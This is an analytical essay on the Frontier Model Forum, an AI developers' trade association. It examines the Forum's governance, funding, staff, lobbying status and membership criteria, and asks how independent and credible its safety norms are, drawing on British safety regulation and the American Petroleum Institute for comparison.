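# The Frontier Model Forum as a Norm-Setter: Independence and Credibility

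## The Frontier Model Forum and the idea of good practice

The Frontier Model Forum is a US non-profit through which several of the largest AI developers work out how to manage the most severe risks of their own products. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023. Member firms fund it and fill the seats on its board, and Chris Meserole leads it as executive director. The Forum focuses on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its main concern is the risk to public safety, such as the possibility that a model might help someone build a biological weapon or carry out an advanced cyberattack.

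The Forum's guidance has no legal force of its own, but it could still matter a great deal. Regulators new to a technology often borrow from the people who build it, and a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may well ask what other companies in the field do. So it matters whether outsiders have good reason to trust norms that AI developers write for themselves. A norm here means any published statement of what developers should do, from an informal brief to a formal standard.

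### Founding and work

Anthropic (2023) and the other three founders announced the Forum on July 26, 2023, in a joint statement. They argued, as Google's *Frontier Model Forum* also does, that governments and industry already agreed on the need for guardrails, and that the US and UK governments, the European Union, the OECD and the G7 had all begun work on them. The four companies said more work was needed on safety standards and on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how safely it behaves, and they offered the Forum as one place to do it. Anna Makanju, then a vice president at OpenAI, added that the companies with the most powerful models had to find common ground and that the Forum could act quickly.

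Writing for Fortune on the same day, Confino (2023) raised another possible motive. He described the Forum as a trade organization that meant to craft new regulations and policies, and suggested that the industry might have just acquired its first true lobby. The Forum states that it does not lobby. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders the following spring, in an announcement dated May 20, 2024 (Frontier Model Forum, *Updates*).

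The Forum has kept three of the four objectives in its founding statement as its mandates. It identifies best practices and supports the development of standards, advances the science of frontier AI safety and security, and helps government, academia, civil society and industry share information. The fourth objective, supporting applications of AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, is no longer listed. The Forum has also narrowed the range of risks it addresses. In 2023 the founders wrote of safety practices for "a wide range of potential risks", but the Forum now deals mainly with weapons of mass destruction and serious cyber threats, and does not offer norms on discrimination or jobs.

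The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists four workstreams under the first mandate. The first covers biological risks, the second the use of AI in cyberattack and cyberdefence, and the third the security of the models themselves, which are attractive targets for theft. The fourth covers frontier frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them.

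The Frontier Model Forum publishes its results in several forms, which it lists on its website. Issue briefs came first, starting in October 2023 with one that explained red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its flaws. Technical reports began in April 2025 and give more detail on how a developer might implement a frontier framework; by February 2026 there were five. The Forum also sends public comments to US agencies that ask for them, on subjects such as the government's AI Action Plan, a draft standard for testing AI systems, and the security of AI agents. Answering an open request for comment is very different from lobbying a senator in private, but it still presents the leading developers' shared view to the officials who write the rules.

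The Forum pursues its science mandate mainly through the AI Safety Fund, which the four founders and several philanthropies financed with $12 million. The fund made 12 grants worth $4 million in its first round, and the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 more recipients in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of how well a model can help a person troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. In March 2025, the member firms signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. The information-sharing mandate also covers government, academia and civil society, but only the firms signed the agreement.

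### Common practice, good practice and formal standards

The Forum's first mandate uses the phrase "best practices", which can mean either what leading companies do or what they ought to do. A reader who confuses the two accepts, without noticing, that the companies already do what they should.

Hearing protection in a noisy workshop illustrates the difference between common practice, a formal standard and good practice. If most workshops of this type hand out ear defenders and do nothing else, that is common practice. A survey of firms could establish this without showing whether the workers keep their hearing. A specification for how much noise an ear defender must block is a formal standard if a recognised standards organisation has adopted it under published rules on who may take part, how much agreement is needed and how to appeal. A workshop can buy ear defenders that meet the specification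 and still do too little, since quieter machinery might have removed the danger altogether. Good practice is whatever arrangement a competent outsider accepts as adequate for the noise in that particular workshop.

The outsider is the important part of that definition, and Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has written that role into its instructions to inspectors. Under HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use* (2003), a standard of risk control counts as good practice once HSE has judged it and recognised it as satisfying the law, provided that it fits the case and the firm applies it properly. Wide adoption is not part of the definition. HSE tells its staff to check, before recognising a practice, that it weighs the risk to individuals and society against the cost of the controls, has a clear scope, and relies as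 much as possible on removing the hazard or controlling it at source and as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment. Only handing out ear defenders would probably fail the last test, even if many workshops did it.

HSE is relaxed, on the other hand, about who holds the pen. At the top of its list of written sources stand its own guidance and the Approved Codes of Practice, which have a special legal status: a firm that stands trial after departing from such a code must show that it complied with the law in some other way. Below these come sources that HSE may recognise if they pass its tests:

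- guidance from other government departments;
- standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO);
- guidance that a body representing a sector has agreed, such as a trade federation, a professional institution or even the governing body of a sport.

Unwritten custom can also qualify as good practice if it is well defined and well established. An industry body can therefore write good practice, but a text does not qualify just because an industry body wrote it.

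Trade associations can also influence what a regulator counts as good practice by taking part in its discussions. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff at the regulator HSE, says that HSE decides what counts as good practice through discussion with employers, trade associations, unions, suppliers, safety professionals and other departments. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the level to which British law expects firms to reduce a risk. A firm may refuse a safety measure only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.) The guide also warns inspectors that the law does not necessarily require everyone to adopt an unusually strict control because a few employers have done so, and that they should not enforce the control until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. Applied to AI, this means that a safeguard is not good practice just because developers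 have adopted it, whether it is a costly one used by two leading developers or a cheap one used by all of them.

Two further features of HSE's approach matter for a technology as young as frontier AI. First, HSE accepts that a new technology may have no relevant good practice at all. The firm must then go back to first principles and compare the risk with the cost of reducing it further. Second, where a single event could harm large numbers of people, following good practice may not be enough, particularly if the circumstances fall partly outside what the practice was meant for. Recognising a norm as good practice would therefore make it a minimum, and a developer would still have to ask what else it could do.

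HSE and the Forum also use "best practice" differently. For HSE, it usually means a level of control above the legal minimum, and so a higher standard than "good practice". The Forum uses "best practices" for practices it has identified itself, and the term doesn't imply that a regulator has reviewed them. Some of the Forum's publications claim less. It describes its July 2024 security brief as a baseline account of how firms currently approach security, which is an honest description of common practice.

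HSE's definition of good practice can be used for frontier models even if HSE does not regulate them. A court, another regulator or a competent body of independent experts can take HSE's place in the definition. Good practice then means a method of risk control that one of these outside bodies accepts as adequate for the case.

### What kind of body the Forum is

Three types of organisation write norms for industries, and people often confuse them. A trade association pursues the common interests of the firms in one industry that fund and govern it. A standards organisation, such as ISO or the British Standards Institution, adopts formal standards by due process, which means that published rules allow affected parties to take part, be heard, get an answer to their objections and appeal. A self-regulatory organisation makes rules for its own members and can discipline them, often under the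 supervision of a public regulator. The textbook case is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees and which can fine American stockbrokers and bar them from the trade.

The Forum is a trade association. It calls itself an "industry-supported non-profit", which is accurate but vague. It is registered under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce, rather than section 501(c)(3), which covers charities. It is unusual for a trade association because its mission is confined to safety and security, and it says it doesn't lobby, although the tax code allows business leagues to do so.

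The Frontier Model Forum is a trade association, not a standards organisation or a self-regulatory organisation. Its mandate is to support the development of standards, and when Amazon and Meta joined, it wrote that it wanted its members' lessons to inform others, including AI safety standards bodies. Its role therefore comes before the formal standard-setting process. It is not a self-regulatory organisation because its publications are guidance and no public regulator has delegated powers to it. These types can overlap, though. The American Petroleum Institute is a trade association for the oil and gas industry that also runs an accredited standards programme, so the Forum's status as a trade association does not determine what its norms are worth.

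### What a norm-setter needs

Kenneth Abbott, a law professor, and Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, offer a better guide in their work on the voluntary codes that companies, campaign groups and governments have drawn up for international business. *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010), which builds on their chapter *The Governance Triangle* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009), names four competences that effective regulation requires. Expertise is knowledge of the business, its technology and the values at stake. Operational capacity is the money, staff and management needed to put a norm into effect. Representativeness is the degree to which the body that sets a norm speaks for everyone the norm affects. Independence is freedom from the firms that the norm is supposed to restrain. A practical test of independence is whether the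 body could adopt a norm that its funders oppose and still keep its money, staff and mandate.

Abbott and Snidal argue that no single type of actor has all four. Schemes run by firms have unmatched business expertise and managerial capacity, but they lack independence and represent narrow economic interests. Campaign groups have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, with strong independence but weak knowledge of the business. Mixed schemes, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which brings together timber companies and environmental groups, have more of the four but suffer from mutual suspicion and slow bargaining. Abbott and Snidal reach these judgements by argument rather than measurement, and their cases concern labour rights, human rights and the environment. Still, their description of firm-run schemes fits the Forum closely enough to serve as a starting presumption, which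 evidence about the Forum itself could overturn.

How much the lack of independence matters depends on the norm. Abbott and Snidal distinguish technical standards from regulatory ones by firms' incentives. With a technical standard, each firm gains by doing what the others do, as with the shape of a plug. Part of the Forum's work is close to this. One example is a draft scale for grading jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), which is open for comment until December 21, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. Everyone benefits if "critical" means the same thing at every company, and no company gains much by using its own definition.

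Regulatory standards pose a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that three months of testing before release would make every frontier model safer. All developers might prefer a world in which they all test for three months, but each would gain more by releasing early while its rivals wait. Companies in that position have a reason to agree on a norm that requires little of them. They also have reason to agree on a serious one, because a disaster at one developer could lead to public anger and strict laws that affect them all. Abbott and Snidal accept that many executives have sincere ethical commitments and that most firms want a good reputation, but they expect firms to put profit first and to oppose regulation that threatens it.

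An outsider who reads the finished norm usually can't tell which reason prevailed, so a norm can be correct without being credible. It is correct if following it controls the risk, and credible if people who can't check that themselves have good grounds to believe it. If the member firms' engineers, who know their models better than anyone else, wrote an entirely correct brief on testing for biological risk, a sceptical official would still see a text from companies that must pay for whatever it recommends. The brief might have looked much the same if the companies had picked the cheapest test that sounded respectable. Abbott and Snidal observe that self-regulation tends to be opaque to outsiders, which leaves room for opportunists and makes it hard for firms acting in good faith to be believed.

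The opposite failure is just as possible. An independent and representative body could hold long hearings and answer every objection but still set a threshold in the wrong place, because the people who understood the models did not take part or because nobody understood them yet. HSE allows for this when it notes that good practice may change as knowledge of a hazard grows. A practice that deserved recognition at the time may turn out to have protected people less than everyone thought. Expertise therefore mainly affects whether a norm is correct, and independence mainly affects whether it is credible. Even if a laboratory result shows that a safeguard works, an outsider cannot tell from it whether the Forum would have published the opposite result.

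## Who controls and pays for the Forum

Outsiders should place less trust in a Forum brief that approves of a safeguard if the Forum would readily have approved of one that was too weak.

### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose there are 200 proposed safeguards, and 100 of them are good enough to control the risk. An outsider can't tell which, so they start with a 50% probability that any given safeguard suffices. An independent body that knows the field but makes mistakes then reviews all 200. It endorses 90 of the 100 safeguards that suffice and 20 of the 100 that don't. Since 90 of its 110 endorsements are correct, an outsider who hears that a safeguard was endorsed should raise the probability that it suffices to about 82%.

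Now suppose a different body reviews the same 200 safeguards, and its funders would have to pay for anything stricter. It endorses 95 of the safeguards that suffice and 70 of those that don't, so 58% of its 165 endorsements are correct. Its endorsement therefore raises the outsider's confidence in a safeguard only slightly, from 50% to 58%.

This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. An endorsement multiplies the odds that the safeguards suffice by the rate at which the body endorses safeguards that suffice, divided by the rate at which it endorses safeguards that don't. This ratio is 90 to 20, or 4.5, for the independent body and 95 to 70, or about 1.4, for the interested body. The interested body in this example is slightly better at recognising safeguards that work. Its endorsement is weaker evidence only because it also endorses so many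 that fail, and more expertise would help only if it lowered the 70.

A demand for stricter safeguards is very different from an endorsement. The interested body refuses to endorse 5 of the safeguards that suffice and 30 of those that don't, so when it asks for more, the probability that more is needed rises to 30 in 35, or 86%. The independent body is only slightly more reliable, with 80 of its 90 refusals (89%) correct.

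| Invented figures | Independent body | Interested body |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a safeguard that suffices | 90% | 95% |
| Endorses a safeguard that does not suffice | 20% | 70% |
| Probability that the safeguard suffices, after an endorsement | 82% | 58% |
| Probability that more is needed, after a demand for more | 89% | 86% |

Readers could therefore give a lot of weight to the Forum's published recommendations that would be expensive for member firms, and little to its findings that their current practice is adequate.

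However, a demand for more only goes against a company's interest if that company bears the cost. Large developers can afford tests that would ruin a small competitor, so they may sometimes favour a strict norm because it is strict. If the interested body asked for more in 25 of the 100 cases where the safeguard already sufficed, instead of 5, its demand would be right in only 30 of 55 cases (55%), making it about as weak as its endorsement.

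Nobody has measured these rates for the Forum, and 70% may be much too high for how often it would approve inadequate safeguards. If that rate were 40%, an endorsement would raise the probability that safeguards are adequate to 70%. But the rate depends partly on whether a body could withstand the consequences of refusing, and outsiders can investigate that.

Independence in this sense has four parts. Control is the power to appoint the body's decision-makers. Money covers who funds the body and how long it would last if a funder left. Staff independence depends on who hires, pays and protects the people who draft the norms. Advocacy means arguing the funders' case to government. A body can be independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, a university laboratory might depend on a single company's donations even though the company has no say in who runs it.

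### The board

In its first tax return, which covers July 2023 to June 2024, the Forum described how its members control it. Siviq, a website that republishes data from American non-profits' tax returns, carries the figures and written explanations. The Forum has one class of voting members. Only these members can appoint directors, and each appoints one. The Forum also reported that no governance decision needs approval from anyone outside the board, so the member firms exercise their power through the directors they choose.

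At the end of that year the board had five voting directors. Four came from the founding companies: Anna Makanju from OpenAI, Natasha Crampton from Microsoft, Nicklas Lundblad from Google and Michael Sellitto from Anthropic. The fifth appears to have been Chris Meserole, the executive director, whom the Forum also listed as a director. The company representatives each spent about an hour a week on Forum work and received no pay from the Forum.

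In its annual report for fiscal 2024 and 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed six board members, one for each member firm at the time.

| Member firm | Director | Job at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
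| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

OpenAI and Google replaced their directors after the first tax return, as one would expect if the seats belong to the firms rather than to the individuals.

Four of the six board members have "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles, and none has a title that indicates they lead safety research or security. A policy director knows what worries governments and may be able to make commitments for the company that a researcher can't. But people in these jobs usually represent their employer to the outside world, and a board of them is more likely to notice that a norm would embarrass the companies than that it contains a technical mistake.

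The oddest entry in the tax return is the number of independent directors. The Forum reported that four of its five directors were independent, which seems hard to square with a board that the member firms appoint from their own staff. The explanation lies in the definition that the IRS, the US tax authority, requires. A director counts as independent if all of these were true throughout the year:

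- the director drew no pay as an officer or employee of the body or of a related organisation;
- the director received no more than $10,000 from them as an independent contractor, apart from reasonable pay for serving on the board;
- neither the director nor a family member took part in a transaction with the body that it had to report, such as certain loans or business deals;
- neither of them took part in a transaction of that kind with a related organisation.

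All four conditions concern money or other benefits that a director might get from the organisation. The IRS wants to know whether insiders are enriching themselves at a tax-exempt organisation's expense, so it doesn't count money that a director gives to the organisation. Under its instructions, a director does not lose independence merely by being a donor, whatever the size of the gift.

A director's job at Microsoft or OpenAI falls outside the definition because the firms are not related organisations for tax purposes. Related organisations include parents, subsidiaries and others under common control. A company that appoints one of the five directors does not control the Forum, but the IRS would consider it to have control if it appointed most of the board. The IRS does not treat several companies in the same business as one company, even if they have the same interests.

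Under this definition, the four directors whom AI developers employed counted as independent. The fifth, who did not, was almost certainly Meserole, because the Forum paid him a salary. The Forum had to use this definition because, according to the IRS's guidance page *Form 990 Part VI*, an organisation may not substitute its own. The page adds that the tax definition will differ from others, such as those in state law. Anyone who sees "four of five directors independent" in a database of non-profits could easily take it to mean independent of the AI industry.

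The Forum has a conflict-of-interest policy. According to its return, which Siviq republishes, every director signs a statement each year that they have read the policy and will comply with it, and certain people must also disclose financial interests and family ties that could cause a conflict. The Forum also reported that it regularly monitors and enforces the policy. Such policies work reasonably well against private conflicts, such as a director wanting to steer a contract to a relative, because the other directors can exclude that person from the decision. They are not much use against a conflict that nearly every director shares. In June 2024, Chris Meserole was the only director who did not work for an AI developer, so if the others had stood aside from a vote on how much AI developers should spend on testing, only he would have been left to vote.

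Giving each firm one seat protects the Forum from control by any single member. If one company objected to a norm and the other five wanted it, the objector would lose under simple majority voting, though the Forum may not approve its publications this way. The firms compete, and a company that already runs an expensive test has good reason to want its rivals to run it too. So the Forum could well adopt a norm that one of its funders opposes. It is much harder to see how it could adopt one that all of them oppose, because the board has no other members. In 2023 the founders promised an advisory board, but advisers would not have changed who appoints the directors.

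### Fees and reserves

The Forum took in $2,001,096 in its first year, according to the return, of which $2,000,000 was membership dues. Its funding therefore came almost entirely from the companies whose conduct its norms address. The Forum also reports operating revenue of $2,000,000 for fiscal 2024 and $3,000,000 for fiscal 2025. The fiscal 2024 figure probably covers the same twelve months as the return, although the Forum called that year fiscal 2023 when it filed.

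Neither document gives the fee that each firm pays, but it appears to be about $500,000 a year. Dividing $2 million among the four founding firms gives $500,000 each, as does dividing $3 million among six firms. At the end of June 2024 the Forum was also still owed exactly $500,000, which looks like one firm's unpaid fee. This inference could be wrong, because the firms might pay different amounts that happen to add up to round numbers, and Amazon and Meta, which joined just before the first year ended, may have contributed to that year's total.

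If the inference is right, each of the six firms supplied a sixth of the Forum's income in fiscal 2025. The Forum would lose $500,000 a year if one firm left in protest, and a third of its income if two did. The fee is trivial for companies of this size, so none of them needs to leave to save money. But a firm that stays has very little invested in the Forum and could leave at no financial cost.

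How much a departure would hurt the Forum depends on its savings. In its first year it spent $1,026,420, just over half of what it took in, and ended the year with net assets of $974,676. More than half of that was the $500,000 it had not yet collected. It held $403,356 in cash and savings, which would have lasted a little under five months at that year's average rate of spending, or about ten and a half months if the missing $500,000 arrived. The average also understates later costs, because the Forum hired its executive director in October 2023 and its second employee in March 2024. A trade association does not need an endowment, and plenty of small non-profits have thinner reserves. But a body that wanted to publish something all its members disliked would need enough money to keep operating if they withheld their next payments.

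The Forum could have coped with a smaller quarrel in its first year, because two of its four founding fees would have given it $1 million, nearly enough to cover its spending. Spending was low because the Forum had few staff. Salaries, payroll taxes and benefits came to $401,888, about 39% of expenses. Another $202,278 went to legal fees, $165,105 to advertising and $73,882 to travel. Whether the Forum has kept that margin as it has grown depends on how quickly its spending has risen with its income. Across fiscal 2024 and 2025, programmes accounted for between 55% and 61% of spending and administration for between 35% and 42%.

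Outsiders have to take these figures partly on trust. The Forum reported that no independent accountant had audited, reviewed or compiled its first-year financial statements, although an outside accounting firm, Wegner CPAs, prepared the return. A new organisation with two employees can reasonably put off an audit for a year. An audit would check whether the Forum really spent $202,278 on lawyers, but not whether its funders had influenced a brief on biological risk.

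### Outside money and the AI Safety Fund

Some of the money connected to the Forum comes from people who don't develop frontier models. The AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research, started in late 2023 with support from the founding firms and four philanthropic backers. The Forum lists the four as Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. At least two of them have ties to the industry. Eric Schmidt, who set up Schmidt Sciences with his wife Wendy, used to run Google, and Tallinn led an early round of investment in Anthropic.

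The $12 million fund is four times as large as the Forum's revenue in fiscal 2025, but it pays for grants, and the Forum's own annual budget still comes from members' fees. The fund's donors do not appoint directors, because only voting members can. If all four philanthropies disliked a norm that the Forum was about to publish, they could complain or decline to give again, but they couldn't vote against it.

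Outside money may still change the evidence available to the Forum. The first round of grants paid for biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities and ways to detect deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The second, in November 2025, covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and synthetic content. The programme funded SecureBio's virology test and a set of about 1,000 prompts from the company Nemesys Insights, which measures how far a model could help someone develop a bacterial weapon. Nemesys has mapped its prompts onto the steps an attacker would have to take, so a developer can see where a model gives the most help.

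A test built by an outsider can produce results that a developer doesn't like, and a developer that helped pay for the test can't easily dismiss it as the work of a hostile critic. SecureBio's questions are available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, so people outside the member firms can run them. The Nemesys material was still awaiting a review of whether publishing it would be dangerous. That precaution is sensible for a thousand prompts about bacterial weapons, but outsiders can't check the work until the review ends.

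The fund's independence depends heavily on who chooses the grants. At first the Meridian Institute, a non-profit that brings together groups with different interests, managed the fund, which put a separate organisation between the AI companies and the researchers. In June 2025 the institute announced that it would wind down, and the Forum took over the fund and made the second round of grants itself. There is no sign that the companies wanted this change in order to gain influence, since the institute was closing and the fund needed a new manager. Still, researchers who want another grant now apply to an organisation whose board is made up of representatives of the companies whose models they may criticise.

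The Forum's tax return for the year to June 2024 recorded no grants, which makes sense if the Meridian Institute still held the fund's money. Returns for years after the transfer should show grants.

Less than $2.8 million can remain after the two rounds, and the Forum plans to spend it on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research. Such projects can be valuable, but whoever defines them decides which obstacles are urgent. A fund that invited researchers to look for any problem with frontier models would leave that choice to them.

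Philanthropic money would do more for the Forum's independence if it paid for the Forum's own staff. For instance, if foundations covered half of the annual budget under a five-year commitment, the Forum could lose several member firms without closing. The firms would still appoint the board, however, and could use it to block a norm. Giving outsiders board seats would address this problem, but members could still cut off the Forum's funding if they remained its only source.

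### The staff

The staff are in one respect more independent of the member firms than the board is. Meserole, the executive director, worked full-time for the Forum and drew his salary from it, rather than being lent and paid by a member firm, as sometimes happens when industries set up a joint body. In the return Siviq republishes, the Forum reported that nobody on its list of officers and directors had received pay from an unrelated organisation for services to the Forum, so no member firm topped up his salary. The Forum also reported that independent people set his pay using data on comparable jobs.

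Member fees still pay the executive director's salary, and the Frontier Model Forum describes the director as working under the oversight of a board of member representatives. If the staff drafted a norm that asked every developer to test its models for three months before release, and all six firms disliked it, the board could ask for another draft without dismissing anyone. More likely, the staff would foresee the objection and write something milder in the first place. There is no evidence that this has happened at the Forum, though it would leave very little evidence if it had.

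Outsiders are also unlikely to hear about such a disagreement from people inside the Forum. In its first year, the Forum had no whistleblower policy, which is a written promise to protect employees who report wrongdoing, and no written policy on keeping documents. Federal tax law generally doesn't require either, but the IRS asks every organisation about such policies because it thinks they generally improve tax compliance. It accepts that the right policies depend on an organisation's size, type and culture.

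It would be unfair to make much of the missing whistleblower policy, because the Forum had only one employee until March 2024. The Forum said in the return that it had spent the year developing its governing documents and planned to do more the next year, so it may well have adopted a policy since. But an ordinary policy would not help much if the Forum weakened its own guidance. These policies usually cover fraud, theft and other illegal conduct, and a trade association can legally weaken its guidance. To be useful to readers of the Forum's norms, a policy would have to let staff publish disagreements with the board about the substance of a brief, much as a judge can publish a dissent.

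### Lobbying

The oil industry shows why a standard-setter's advocacy matters. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers, and oil leaked from the well for almost three months. President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate, and its January 2011 report criticised the American Petroleum Institute (API) as well as the companies on the rig. The Interior Department had relied on API's standards when it wrote its safety rules, and the commission judged that API's work as the industry's chief lobbyist had compromised it as a standard-setter.

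According to the commission, API regularly resisted regulations that officials thought would make drilling safer, because they would also raise its cost. People in the industry told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly reflected what almost every operator could already do. Because the government built on those standards, their weaknesses carried over into federal regulation.

Lobbying is likely to compromise a trade association's standards. An association that has told Congress that current practice is safe can't comfortably publish a standard implying otherwise, because its opponents would quote the standard against it at the next hearing. In the invented example above, this would make the interested body endorse inadequate safeguards more often. API had plenty of expertise about drilling, but readers of its standards couldn't tell how much of that expertise its lobbying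 had kept out.

The Frontier Model Forum says it "does not engage in lobbying". If this is true, the Forum has avoided the particular arrangement that the commission criticised, and Confino was wrong, at least in the narrow sense, to suspect in 2023 that the industry had just acquired its first true lobby.

The Forum's tax return gives limited evidence of how much it lobbies. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025), a business league that lobbies must normally either tell its members what share of their dues paid for lobbying, which they can't deduct from their taxable income, or pay a tax itself. These rules don't apply if the league spent no more than $2,000 on lobbying, used only its own staff to do it, and made no political or foreign lobbying expenditures. The Forum claimed this exception for its first year.

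That claim is consistent with no lobbying, or with one employee working on it for a few days, but not with hiring a lobbying firm. It also rules out paying for a publicity campaign about a bill, because the IRS counts attempts to sway the public on legislation as lobbying, and an organization that pays for them can't use the exception. If the claim is accurate, none of the $165,105 that the Forum spent on advertising went to such a campaign. The return is the Forum's own account, but a statement to a tax authority should carry more weight than one on a website.

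The tax definition of lobbying is narrow, however. Apart from election campaigns, it covers attempts to influence legislation and direct contact with a short list of senior executive branch officials, such as the president, White House staff, cabinet members and their immediate deputies. It would normally exclude a conversation with a specialist at a standards agency about how to test a model for biological risk. Yet that conversation might have more effect on what developers have to do than a meeting with a senator, particularly when Congress passes few laws about AI.

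The Forum's public comments are in this grey area. Some look like technical advice. A government agency that publishes a draft standard for testing AI systems wants to know whether the tests work, and the Forum's members run more such tests than almost anyone. For charities, the IRS does not count replies to a government body's written request for technical advice as direct lobbying. That exemption does not cover the Forum, which is a business league, but the reasoning behind it is sensible enough.

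The comment on the AI Action Plan is harder to describe as technical advice. In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public which AI policies it should adopt, and anyone who replied was trying to influence policy in the ordinary sense. The Forum's first tax return covers an earlier year, so it can't show how the Forum classified its reply for tax purposes. "Does not lobby" may be accurate under the tax code, but a reasonable person would still say that the Forum does some advocacy.

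The Forum's comments to government agencies are at least public, which makes them much easier to judge than private meetings. A sceptic could compare each one with what the member firms told the same agency under their own names. If the Forum only repeated what its members had already asked for, it would look like their lobbying group. If it asked the government to require something costly of all six firms, that would be evidence of independence, unless the costs fell mainly on smaller rivals.

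The most important difference from API is that the AI companies lobby Congress through their own government-relations staff rather than through the Forum. This separation is useful because the Forum has no legislative record to defend when it drafts a norm. But the separation is less complete on the board. A director whose job includes assuring governments that their company manages its risks well would still find it awkward to approve a brief that implied otherwise.

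## Who may join, and who has no seat

Each member firm appoints one director, so the admission rules also determine who controls the Forum. It has six members, all American companies, and has not announced a new one since May 2024.

### What an applicant must show

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria: capability, safety and willingness to contribute. An applicant must provide evidence of capability, meaning the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. A cloud company that sells access to another firm's model could therefore qualify even if it has never built a frontier model.

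The safety criterion is the most detailed. An applicant must:

- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them;
- provide evidence that it assesses the safety of its models throughout their life, and that these reviews may delay or suspend a model's deployment;
- provide evidence that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of AI's effects on society.

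Finally, an applicant must commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities and to supporting it financially for at least three years. At the apparent fee of about $500,000 a year, three years would total about $1.5 million, a small sum for Google but a large one for a start-up. The commitment also makes it harder for a new member to leave over a brief it dislikes. If Amazon and Meta made the same commitment when they joined in May 2024, it lasts until at least May 2027.

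The membership criteria were much vaguer when Anthropic and the other founders announced the Forum (Anthropic, 2023). The Forum described them differently again when it admitted Amazon and Meta.

| | Launch, July 2023 | Amazon and Meta join, May 2024 | Current criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Develops and deploys frontier models | Is building toward frontier models or deploying them | Has the expertise and resources to develop them or deploy them at scale |
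| Safety | Strong commitment, including technical and institutional approaches | Track record of building safeguards into development | Published guidelines, reviews that may delay deployment, support for outside research |
| Contribution | Joins initiatives and supports the Forum's functioning | Commits to contributing to the mission | Joins workshops and activities, and pays for at least three years |

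The capability criterion has become looser, since a company no longer has to both develop and deploy frontier models. The safety criterion has become more specific, and outsiders can check part of it by looking up whether a company has published guidelines. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member firm has published a frontier framework.

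The requirement for safety reviews is harder to assess from outside. A company can meet it with a review process that could delay a model, even if the process never has. The absence of delays may mean that the company fixes every problem before the final review, but it might also mean that its reviewers approve everything. Applicants submit their evidence to the Forum, and the criteria don't specify who judges it. If the board does, an applicant's competitors decide whether its safety record is good enough. Whether members still meet the criteria years after admission is a separate question.

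The criteria also partly reflect the Forum's broader ambitions in 2023. Applicants must acknowledge risks to society and support research on them, although the Forum now concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks.

### The 12-month rule

The founders originally defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities "currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition would have excluded at least three of the four founders, because only one developer at a time can have a model better than all existing ones. Even that model would no longer qualify once released, because it would then be an existing model itself.

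The Forum now uses a more practical definition for membership. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use a range of performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broader than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute to its work. In effect, a developer qualifies if it is less than about a year behind the leader.

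The Forum names no single benchmark, but the rule can be illustrated with the capabilities index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On October 1, 2026, a developer's model would have to outscore every model that had been widely deployed for at least a year. The best of those was probably OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scores 150, so any model above 150 would count as a frontier model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 167 in September 2026, would qualify.

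The bar rises as the older models improve. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the bar rises at the same rate, a developer whose best model scores 155 would pass in October 2026 but fail a little over four months later, unless it had released a better one. A developer that offers its strongest model to only a few customers doesn't raise the bar for anyone else, because the model is not widely deployed.

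Several developers outside the Forum would probably pass. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI, released Grok 4.6 in August 2026 and, according to 9to5Mac, claimed that it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That same month, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a test model, which Bloomberg described as a rival to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 are both much newer than GPT-5. Neither comparison is an Epoch score, and companies tend to choose tests that favor their products, but both developers would pass easily if the claims are even roughly right.

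Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are harder to place, because they have usually trailed the largest developers. For a company near the threshold, admission could depend on which tests the Forum used. A model might score below GPT-5 on a broad index but above it on a test of laboratory biology, and the Forum's definition allows either kind of evidence. Since the admission criterion requires expertise and resources, a well-funded company that had not yet built a frontier model might persuade the Forum that it could.

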